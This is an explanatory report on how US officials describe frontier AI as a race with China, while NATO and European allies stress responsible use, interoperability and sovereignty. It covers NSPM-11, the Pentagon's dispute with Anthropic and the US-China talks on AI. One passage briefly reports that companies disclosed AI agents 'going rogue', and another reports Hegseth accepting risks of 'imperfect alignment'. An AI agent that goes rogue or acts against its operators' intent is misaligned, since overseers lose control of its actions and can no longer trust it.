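# How the United States and its European allies frame frontier AI differently

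## What is being compared, and what had the allies agreed before 2025?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic treat these models as a matter of national security, but since 2025 they have described them differently. US officials mostly speak of a contest with China that one side will win. European governments, the European Union and NATO talk more about using the technology responsibly and making it work across allied forces, and increasingly about not having to depend on a foreign supplier. Between 2020 and 2024, however, the United States and its allies wrote down much the same rules for military AI, and American officials drafted a good part of them.

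### The terms

The *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which President Biden signed in October 2024, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar tests. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. Older military AI systems, such as face recognition software, fall outside the definition because each did only one job.

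Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger idea. It means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, so a single system could draft a treaty and plan a supply convoy as well as the people who do those jobs now. Definitions vary, and official texts tend to avoid the term. It appears in neither the declaration that governments agreed at Bletchley Park in 2023 nor the public versions of NATO's AI strategies.

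Framing means the choice of what problem a technology poses, who the rival or victim is, and what response follows. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. An official who fears that China will have such a model first will want to build faster and keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. This is the race framing, in which frontier AI is a contest with China that gives the first or faster side a lasting advantage. A colleague may worry instead that an officer will act on the model's output without checking it, and so ask for tests, training and a named person who answers for the result. This is the responsible-use framing, in which military and security AI is chiefly something to adopt lawfully, with testing and human accountability. One official can hold both views.

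Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to exchange data and operate together. For example, a Polish artillery battery and a French drone are interoperable if the battery can read target coordinates directly from the drone's software. AI sovereignty is a state's ability to use, run or build the AI it needs without another state being able to cut it off. A defence ministry has a modest version if it runs a model on its own computers and could keep running it if the foreign maker withdrew all service. A far more expensive version would also involve owning the compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run models) and training the models at home. Politicians use the word "sovereignty" for both versions.

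### Who counts as an ally

"Allies" here means the European members of NATO, including the United Kingdom, as well as Canada and the EU and NATO as institutions. Spatafora (2026) points out in *The Union, the Star and the Eagle* that the EU and NATO share 23 members. But the two differ in mandate and outlook, and this shows in how they write about AI.

The EU regulates a market and distributes funding, but it has no army, and its treaties leave national security to the member states. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, which Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe as the first binding regulation specifically about AI. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its *Recital 24* bases this exclusion partly on the national security clause in the EU treaty, Article 4(2). So when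 EU officials connect AI with security, they rely on market rules, industrial funding and efforts to depend less on outside suppliers.

NATO is a military alliance whose members' armed forces have to be able to fight together. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence*, a think-tank paper on NATO and the EU, puts interoperability first among NATO's aims, and sovereignty and industrial capacity first among the EU's. Because NATO decides by consensus and the United States is a member, a NATO strategy is weak evidence of a purely European view, but better evidence of what Americans and Europeans could both agree to at the time.

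National defence ministries buy the weapons and are responsible for the soldiers who use them. Spatafora stresses that EU governments keep the final say over what to buy and from whom. NATO and the EU do not see all of each other's plans. NATO gives EU staff no access to the classified parts of its defence planning, and the dispute between Türkiye and Cyprus has long limited the formal relationship between the two institutions.

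### The shared rules, 2020 to 2024

The Pentagon acted first, adopting five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Stanley-Lockman found in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021) that American officials had since made "responsible AI" their framework for work both at home and with allies.

NATO followed in 2021 with its first AI strategy. It aims to encourage responsible use, speed up adoption while improving interoperability, protect allied technology, and guard against malicious use by others. Its core is six principles of responsible use, which the allies promised to apply to any AI they develop or consider deploying. A program that picks out people and vehicles in drone footage illustrates what each principle requires.

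*Lawfulness* means that the program must comply with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and, where it applies, human rights law. *Responsibility and accountability* means that a person answers for the consequences when a commander acts on the program's output. *Explainability and traceability* means that people must be able to understand, to an appropriate degree, how the program reaches its results, and that NATO or national reviewers must be able to verify this. *Reliability* means that the program must have a well-defined use, such as spotting vehicles in open country, and be tested within that use throughout its service. *Governability* means that operators must be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch the program off. *Bias mitigation* requires active steps against unintended bias in the program and its data. NATO had traits such as gender and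 ethnicity in mind, so here it would mean checking that the program does not wrongly mark people of one ethnic group as suspects more often than people of other groups.

Much in these sentences depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted, and the principles do not change any existing legal obligation. NATO also presented the principles as a way to enable interoperability, so responsible use was partly a means of fighting together. Presumably, an army that does not know how an ally tested its software has good reason to keep that software out of its own command system, and common standards remove some of the doubt. The strategy names no rival country and refers only to "state and non-state actors".

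American diplomats then promoted the same vocabulary to the rest of the world. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, they unveiled the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Few states endorsed it at first. Palayer and Bruun report that the United States then dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command and control because some governments read it as legitimizing nuclear weapons. The revised text of November 2023 contains ten measures, and 58 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. In *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, Wang reported in November 2023 that Britain, Canada, France and Germany were among the early endorsers and that China was not.

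Several of the ten measures closely follow NATO's principles. These measures include legal reviews to keep use lawful, well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate it. Others go into more practical detail, such as having senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems with high-consequence uses, and training users against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, trace the measure on bias directly to the Pentagon's principles and note how close it is to NATO's wording. They also stress that the Declaration is not legally binding. Steene was a Pentagon official who had worked on the Declaration's text.

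Neither NATO in 2021 nor the Declaration dealt with frontier models in particular. Governments took up that subject in a civilian setting, at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies to match, while accepting that national approaches might differ.

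In this account, everyone is at risk and China is a partner. But already on the summit's second day, a smaller group, including the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the EU, agreed with leading AI companies to collaborate on testing new models for national security and other risks. The UK government's (2023) list of the group does not include China, which also did not join the ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

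NATO revised its 2021 AI strategy in 2024, after generative AI had spread widely, but kept the six principles and four aims. The revision treats "frontier or foundation AI models" as a separate class of general-purpose models that can do complex tasks, and calls it vital for NATO to use the new technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". It adds plans for an alliance-wide testing network and for making all allied AI systems more interoperable. It expresses more urgency than the 2021 version, and more worry about disinformation and the safety of these models in military use. It also now refers to "strategic competitors", but still doesn't name them. Every European ally accepted the revision, which suggests that speed is not a purely American theme.

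### China in US policy before 2025

Biden's memorandum of October 2024 was the last major statement of the old consensus. President Trump replaced it with his own, NSPM-11, in June 2026. Biden's three objectives were to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and to build international rules with allies. He directed the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. He also backed the Political Declaration by name. A companion framework forbade agencies to remove humans from decisions on using nuclear weapons, but let an agency's chief AI officer waive some other safeguards where they would unacceptably hold up critical operations.

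The memorandum and the speech Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave to present it both use race framing. CSIS judged that most of the memorandum sets out how the United States intended to outcompete China, and although the text does not name China, it warns of "losing ground to strategic competitors". Sullivan was more direct. In Sullivan (2024), *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, he told officers at the National War College that the United States had to deploy AI in its security services faster than its rivals did in theirs, or risk squandering its lead. He named the Chinese company Huawei as a competitor for customers around the world, and accused Beijing of using AI for repression and to undermine the security of the United States and its allies.

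In the same speech, Sullivan called responsible development and use the "backbone" of the strategy. He argued that testing and clear rules speed up adoption because people are slow to try a system they doubt is safe. His evidence was an analogy with the early railways, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster. The argument is plausible, and CSIS added that officials who know exactly what the rules forbid are less afraid of breaking them by accident. But it makes part of the case for safeguards depend on whether they do speed up adoption. Someone who shares Sullivan's aim of outpacing China but thinks testing and review cause delays can drop many of the safeguards without giving up that aim. Biden also gave other reasons for the safeguards, above all human rights, but a successor could simply give those reasons less weight.

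American policy had been moving this way for some time. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the chip technology behind advanced AI. According to CSIS, the official justification was mainly China's military use of such chips, especially in connection with weapons of mass destruction, and some allies thought this too weak a reason to reverse 25 years of trade policy. The memorandum added a broader reason, the strategic importance of frontier AI itself. European governments therefore knew well before 2025 that Washington saw itself in a contest with China. In *Munich in the Age of AI*, Xiao (2026) even argues that the United States and Europe reached their 2024 agreement because growing competition with China required a common position. Xiao works at Tsinghua University in Beijing and may overstate the point from that perspective, since China itself signed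 at Bletchley, but the explanation fits the inner circle on testing. The contest with China was already part of US policy before 2025, and after 2024 US officials changed the weight they gave to each half of that policy.

In the memorandum, Biden also committed the government to developing and deploying AI jointly with "select allies and partners". The concrete step toward this was a feasibility study due within 150 days. The deadline fell in March 2025, two months after Biden left office.

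### What the Europeans took for granted

In *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 brief for the Estonian think tank ICDS, Eglit, Jermalavičius and Põder argue that Europeans assumed in these years that US policy would stay within the shared principles, and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with them. This judgement was made in hindsight, and governments seldom write down what they take for granted, but it is plausible. The Pentagon had its principles before NATO did, and American diplomats were recruiting other states to the Declaration, so the United States must have seemed the country least likely to abandon these commitments.

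The Europeans had no way to hold Washington to what the allies had agreed. The NATO principles and the Declaration were political promises. The Declaration does ask that military AI be open to audit, but Steene and Jenks explain that this means audit by a state's own defence staff, with no duty to let outsiders inspect. A European ministry that wanted to inspect an American system would have needed a contract that gave it that right. Biden's measures rested on presidential orders, which the next president can cancel. Palayer and Bruun call these legal grounds fragile, and Trump had vowed before the 2024 election to repeal the executive order that had called for the memorandum.

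## How does Washington describe frontier AI?

Four texts contain most of the American position on frontier AI and national security: a commission's advice to Congress from November 2024, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, a Pentagon strategy of January 2026, and NSPM-11 of June 2026. All four describe AI as a contest that the United States has to win, but they differ on what counts as winning, and only the Action Plan gives America's allies much to do.

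### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Two weeks after the 2024 election, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on China, proposed a crash programme to build AGI. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, said that the members had approved the whole report unanimously.

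The commissioners describe a race with China to reach AGI first. They define AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These criteria are inconsistent, because a system that only equals people would meet the first but not the second. This is a real weakness in a plan for a race, since it leaves unclear when the United States would have won.

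The commissioners asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted AI supplies to get a "DX rating", the highest priority for US defence orders. A chip maker has to fill a DX order before an ordinary one.

The project includes no role for allies. Such a role was conceivable, since the commissioners want "key allies and partners" to share in American leadership in quantum technology in the same list, and British and Canadian scientists worked on the original Manhattan Project. Because the commission can only advise, its list is good evidence of what appointees of both parties would sign in 2024 but much weaker evidence of government policy.

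### The Action Plan

Trump's officials left AGI out of their own plan eight months later. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", defines the race in commercial terms. It argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. A country could win this race without building AGI if enough of the world used its chips and models.

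America's AI Action Plan mostly refers to "competitors" and "adversaries", and names China for specific complaints or worries. It calls for countering Chinese influence in international standards bodies, testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and catching up with the growth of China's electricity grid.

America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, asks agencies to cut regulation, speed up permits for data centres and use AI throughout the government, including the armed forces. It also says that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore proposes research on understanding and controlling models, and tests of frontier models for national security risks, and it tells the Pentagon to keep refining its "Responsible AI" guidance. In mid-2025, then, Washington kept much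 of the responsible-use agenda while describing AI as a race.

America's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" and sets out how allies should help. They should build on American technology, which Washington will export as a complete package, from chips to applications. They should also adopt American export controls and not "backfill", which means selling China what American companies no longer may. If allies do backfill, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A Dutch supplier of chip-making equipment, for example, could face such measures if it took over an American firm's Chinese customers.

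Washington argues that American exports will keep allies from depending on an adversary's technology. That makes sense if China is the only supplier of concern, but the exports don't help a European government that wants to avoid depending on any foreign supplier.

### The Pentagon's strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, issued its AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, uses it to order the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to build on their lead over unnamed adversaries. He counts American companies' skill at building models among the country's existing advantages, and treats the race mainly as a matter of how quickly soldiers get to use those models.

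Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Seven projects must show their progress every month. One develops AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles, and another gives commercial models to the department's three million staff.

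Hegseth justifies the hurry by arguing that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far a model does what the people responsible for it intend. Suppose a new model summarizes intelligence reports well but sometimes leaves out the original analysts' doubts. A cautious officer would hold it back until testers had measured how often this happens. Hegseth's rule favours using it now and correcting it later. He asserts that moving slowly is the greater risk without estimating either one.

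Hegseth keeps the term "Responsible AI" in a heading that replaces "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". In that section, he rejects models with "ideological tuning" and gives officials 180 days to add a clause permitting "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services. He also orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, though he does not repeal the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles by name.

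The strategy mentions allies in one sentence, in which Hegseth promises to "leverage" their access, capabilities, investments and insights. He does not discuss how allied forces would work with an American military that changes its AI models every few weeks. The strategy's classified annex may address some of this.

### What NSPM-11 contains

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, cancelling Biden's October 2024 memorandum. His stated aim is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

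The published text contains neither "China" nor "AGI". Trump writes of "adversaries" and "strategic competitors", and accuses the competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Commentators named China themselves. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, for instance, uses the heading "Competing Against China Requires Speed".

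Trump's memorandum does not name China, but politicians were describing AI as a contest with China that month. Quaggin (2026), in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Biden's memorandum did not name China either, so the omission is a poor guide to how the two presidents differ. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may well be more specific.

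The memorandum has four "pillars". *Adoption* means giving national security staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". *Adaptation* means fitting commercial or open-source models to military and intelligence work, using several suppliers instead of one. *Assurance* covers testing and control, and *accountability* covers lawful use and the responsibility of commanders. Most of the orders have deadlines. For example, agencies had 120 days to revise their procurement rules, start exchanging data and models with each other, and submit standard methods for testing AI.

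The section on assurance is closer to NATO's six principles than a reader might expect from the race language. Systems must be reliable and controllable and must operate within the law, and commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for them. These requirements roughly match four of the principles: lawfulness, responsibility, reliability and governability.

The other two are missing or changed. The published text does not require that people be able to understand or trace how a system reached its result. NATO promised to reduce unintended bias in programs and data, while Trump forbids agencies to "embed ideological bias", which is a different concern. Under NSPM-11, a reviewer who found ethnic bias in a targeting program would have to object that it was unreliable or unlawful.

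The word "interoperability" appears once, and it means something narrower than in NATO's documents. Trump wants AI systems to work together "across the national security enterprise", which he defines as the Department of War, the intelligence services and other American agencies. A model that the CIA and the US Army can both use would meet this goal even if no ally could connect to it.

The text also mentions allies once. The Director of National Intelligence is to study foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, and the Secretary of State is to develop a strategy to engage allies and share the findings with them "as appropriate". The text does not commit the United States to building or testing AI with allies, which Biden had promised to do with a select few. The Director's study also covers foreign "AI governance and policies" that pose such a threat, with no exception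 for friendly countries. Read literally, this could include a European regulation that hurts American companies, though there is no sign that Trump had this in mind.

Experts disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. Michael Horowitz finds more continuity than change in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of assessments by him and Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations. He was a Pentagon official under Biden, so he has no obvious motive to flatter Trump. He points to the memo's emphasis on human accountability, which experts from both parties had long supported, but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply it. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on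 AI* (2026) is harsher, dismissing the memo's language on rights as lip service.

Horowitz has the better case on the safeguards as written, but Washington's relation to other countries changed more than the safeguards did. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, notes in the same publication that the security agencies now do the testing themselves and write the requirements into contracts, whereas a civilian body did the testing under Biden. Allies will probably find it harder to learn from tests inside the Pentagon than from those at a civilian institute.

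### The dispute with Anthropic

NSPM-11 treats AI companies and foreign enemies alike in one passage, which requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are available where agencies still need the company.

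This stemmed from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its contract, which barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes", the same position as in Hegseth's January strategy. When Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, and a legal battle followed. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their models on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

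The Pentagon has a serious argument that it would be strange if a company's managers, who answer to shareholders, could forbid an elected government to do something the law allows, and dangerous if they could do so in the middle of an operation. The counterargument is that the law on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons is unsettled, and that in practice the executive would often interpret it for itself. Nguyen thinks the government has answered the question of who controls a system in use, but not who decides what it may lawfully do. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. Horowitz asks what the country gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

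The race framing does not settle which side of the contract dispute should prevail. If speed matters most, both the dispute and the loss of a top supplier are intolerable delays. The United States has the most AI companies, yet its demand that no outsider be able to cut off American forces is in effect a demand for AI sovereignty. In the same month, the June 2026 access order cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models.

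### Do American officials expect AGI?

Officials who agree that the United States is in a race with China disagree about whether AGI is the goal. The commissioners of 2024 thought it was. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed that American leadership in AGI is vital but considered the Manhattan Project too narrow a model. They preferred the Apollo programme, which they described as a whole-of-society effort. Martell had been the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer under Biden.

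David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan, took nearly the opposite view. In August 2025 he wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, and that the leading models were converging in performance. On that view, no single breakthrough will decide the competition, and market share matters more. Hegseth and Trump avoid the question in their 2026 documents, and both want the newest models quickly, whatever these turn out to be.

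Since then the vocabulary has become more confusing. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, a stronger idea than AGI, but Trump uses it for AI in general. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes an event in September 2026 at which officials celebrated a "Golden Age" of "super intelligence" and unveiled a chatbot for government services. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". So when American officials now speak of superintelligence, they are not necessarily predicting AI that far surpasses people.

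### Is the race argument sound?

No official sets out the whole argument in one place, but the speeches and documents rely on something like this:

1. The lead in AI is decisive, because whoever gets ahead gains an advantage that lasts.
2. China is able to take the lead.
3. Speed decides who leads.
4. Restraint therefore costs more than it is worth, since any delay helps China.

The first premise is strongest if AGI is near. AI that can do the work of AI researchers might improve itself, and a lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners in 2024, argued more modestly from history that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. But the atomic bomb, which the commission took as its model, gave the United States a monopoly for only four years.

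American officials don't seem to expect a long monopoly either. The Action Plan says the dangers of American frontier models are probably a preview of what adversaries will possess "in the near future". In NSPM-11, Trump orders agencies to help companies resist "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, which can reduce the advantage of being first.

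The race framing has good reasons behind it, but they fall well short of showing that the advantage would be "decisive and enduring". Even a short lead is valuable, because a government that has the best hacking model six months before its rival can use it to repair its own networks. The commercial lead described in the Action Plan could also last longer than any one model, because customers who have built on one country's chips and software find it expensive to switch.

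Officials contradict each other on the second premise. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's report, which put the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. Trump said in September 2026 that America was "leading China by a lot". Both beliefs serve as reasons to go faster, the first to avoid falling behind and the second to protect the lead. That is a reason to be a little suspicious, since it is hard to see what news about China would persuade these officials to slow down.

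Even if China is able to take the lead, it may not be trying to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was in a national race to AGI, and that American talk of a race could help start one. Critics of the commission complained in 2024 that its evidence for such a race was thin. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 fits this view. It sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030, but none for reaching AGI.

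The Chinese company DeepSeek, however, has said since its founding in 2023 that it is pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. Even if the Chinese government does not direct such work now, it could adopt it later without announcing it. That possibility justifies watching Chinese laboratories closely, but it does not establish that Beijing is already in the race the commission described.

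The evidence for a contest over customers is better. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Beijing is trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI. So "fiction" seems too strong a word for the race in the Action Plan, but about right for the one in the commission's report, at least on the evidence of 2024.

The third premise confuses the speed of inventing better models with the speed of putting them to use. Hegseth is mostly concerned with the second, which a government can slow by skipping tests. The Action Plan found that AI's main bottleneck was slow adoption, and listed distrust of the technology and the lack of clear standards among the causes. If that is right, good testing saves time, as Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan had argued. Hegseth could answer that soldiers learn to trust a tool by using it, and that peacetime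 procurement is slow for many reasons unrelated to safety. He is surely right about some of the paperwork, but soldiers who have seen a system fail badly may refuse to use the next one.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would hold only for one-sided restraint. The United States would lose some of its lead if it paused and China did not, but the gap would stay about the same if both paused and could verify each other's compliance. The argument therefore depends on whether Washington and Beijing can reach any agreement, a question Trump had to address publicly in September 2026.

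### The accord and the talks with China

By then the pressure to slow down was coming from the industry itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on the leading companies to slow their development of AI, while Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted to let safety measures catch up. Rugaber and colleagues report that companies had been disclosing more and more cases of AI agents going rogue. But Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger.

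Trump sided with Huang and Zuckerberg. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on 26 September he likened fears of AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change and said that people calling for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress. He also turned down cooperation with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he met the heads of the big AI companies at the White House. Afterwards he again rejected both a slowdown and joint safety work with Beijing, according to Gillund's *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid* (2026), a report in the Norwegian daily *Klassekampen*.

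Trump instead offered a voluntary accord, which he signed at that meeting with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. Each company's main promises are internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort.

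The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Until then, a company that breaks its promise risks little more than embarrassment. An outside audit could still be useful, depending on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish. The accord let Trump respond to public fear of AI while still claiming that restraint helps China. Amodei, who signed it despite his company's dispute with the Pentagon, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

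Meanwhile, Trump's officials were talking to China about AI safety. The two governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks with the stock diplomatic phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg calls these talks the countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had already discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

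At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump had rejected cooperation only days earlier. The most likely explanation is that he distinguishes between a hotline, which doesn't disadvantage the country that is ahead in AI, and joint research or shared limits, which might.

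Bessent made the same distinction more politely in a speech on 10 November, which *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarizes. He spoke of competing for supremacy while guarding against shared risks. Besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This would be a real concession, because each government would have to tell its main rival something about how it finds dangerous abilities in a model. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

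Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged coordination on safety and Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The meeting was warm, but Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that it left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the détente.

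Bessent announced the most substantial result the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in November 2024, about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also goes further than NSPM-11, which holds commanders accountable for AI but does not require them to take part in each decision. However, "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone chose the area and switched the system on.

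## How do NATO and European defence ministries describe it?

The leaders of NATO's 32 members met in Ankara in July 2026, a month after Trump signed NSPM-11. In the only sentence about AI in *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, they wrote that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". A warfighting cloud is a shared pool of data and computing power that forces from several countries can use during an operation.

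"Powerful AI models" presumably means frontier models, but the leaders use neither that term nor "AGI". They call Russia a long-term threat and do not mention China or a race, although in their 2024 declaration they called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war against Ukraine.

The declaration also leaves out responsible use. It is very short, and NATO's six principles still apply, but someone who read only the declaration would not guess that European governments think AI should be handled with care.

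The brevity was deliberate. Before the summit, The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reported that an official had told Politico AI and cyber would get only brief mentions. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing topics on which they lack consensus. Access to American models was an obvious candidate, since Washington had lifted the June 2026 access order only a week earlier.

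### NATO's race to adopt

NATO's longer documents do use the language of a race. In June 2025, NATO leaders endorsed the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which aims "to win the technology adoption race". Euronews (2025) quotes Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, as saying, "We are in what we call a tech race."

The allies set themselves a general limit of 24 months between identifying a need and having a new product in their armed forces. They allow three months to find out what is on the market and 12 for testing and integration, which leaves about nine for everything else, including the contract. Products that do well in tests receive a "NATO Innovation Badge", so that other countries can buy them with more confidence.

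The plan covers new technology in general. It does not mention AI, AGI or China, and refers only to "strategic competitors and potential adversaries" who are narrowing NATO's lead. Its timetable is longer than Hegseth's 30-day limit for new models, and suits drones better than frontier models, which would probably be superseded several times before any soldier used them.

NATO and Hegseth both accept more risk for the sake of speed, but they accept different risks. The allies accept "acquisition and procedural risks", such as the risk that a ministry pays for a prototype that then fails its tests, but they still promise to follow international law and NATO's six principles. Hegseth also accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" in models already in service. The Trump administration endorsed NATO's plan along with all the other allies, so both sides evidently accepted a race to adopt technology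 in 2025.

In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) separates the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. The United States and China lead in building frontier models, while smaller countries have better chances in the other two races. The US commission that proposed a Manhattan Project in 2024 wanted to win the race to build. NATO's plan and most of Hegseth's strategy are about finding uses for AI.

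NATO's *Alliance Digital Strategy* (January 2026) goes into more detail on AI. The allies want to promote and accelerate the wide use of AI in NATO's digital services "with consideration for" the principles of responsible use, a weaker phrase than their 2021 promise to apply them. They want AI to help soldiers near the front see what is happening around them, decide quickly, and keep operating when an enemy disrupts their communications. The last goal presumably requires models that run on equipment at the front, without relying on a distant data centre. The strategy warns of "authoritarian nations" but does not name China, and it mentions neither AGI nor frontier models.

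NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which works on modernizing the alliance's forces, had described the goal in similar terms a year earlier. Its *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promises "unprecedented speed, precision, and insight".

At Ankara, NATO also published its first public list of needs for innovators to address. The five needs are more effective large land formations, air and missile defence, deep strikes, medical evacuation and logistics. AI could contribute to all five but is not on the list. This fits the approach of the 2025 plan, in which the allies describe a military problem and let companies propose the technology, so AI comes up only if it helps solve the problem.

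### Britain, France and Germany

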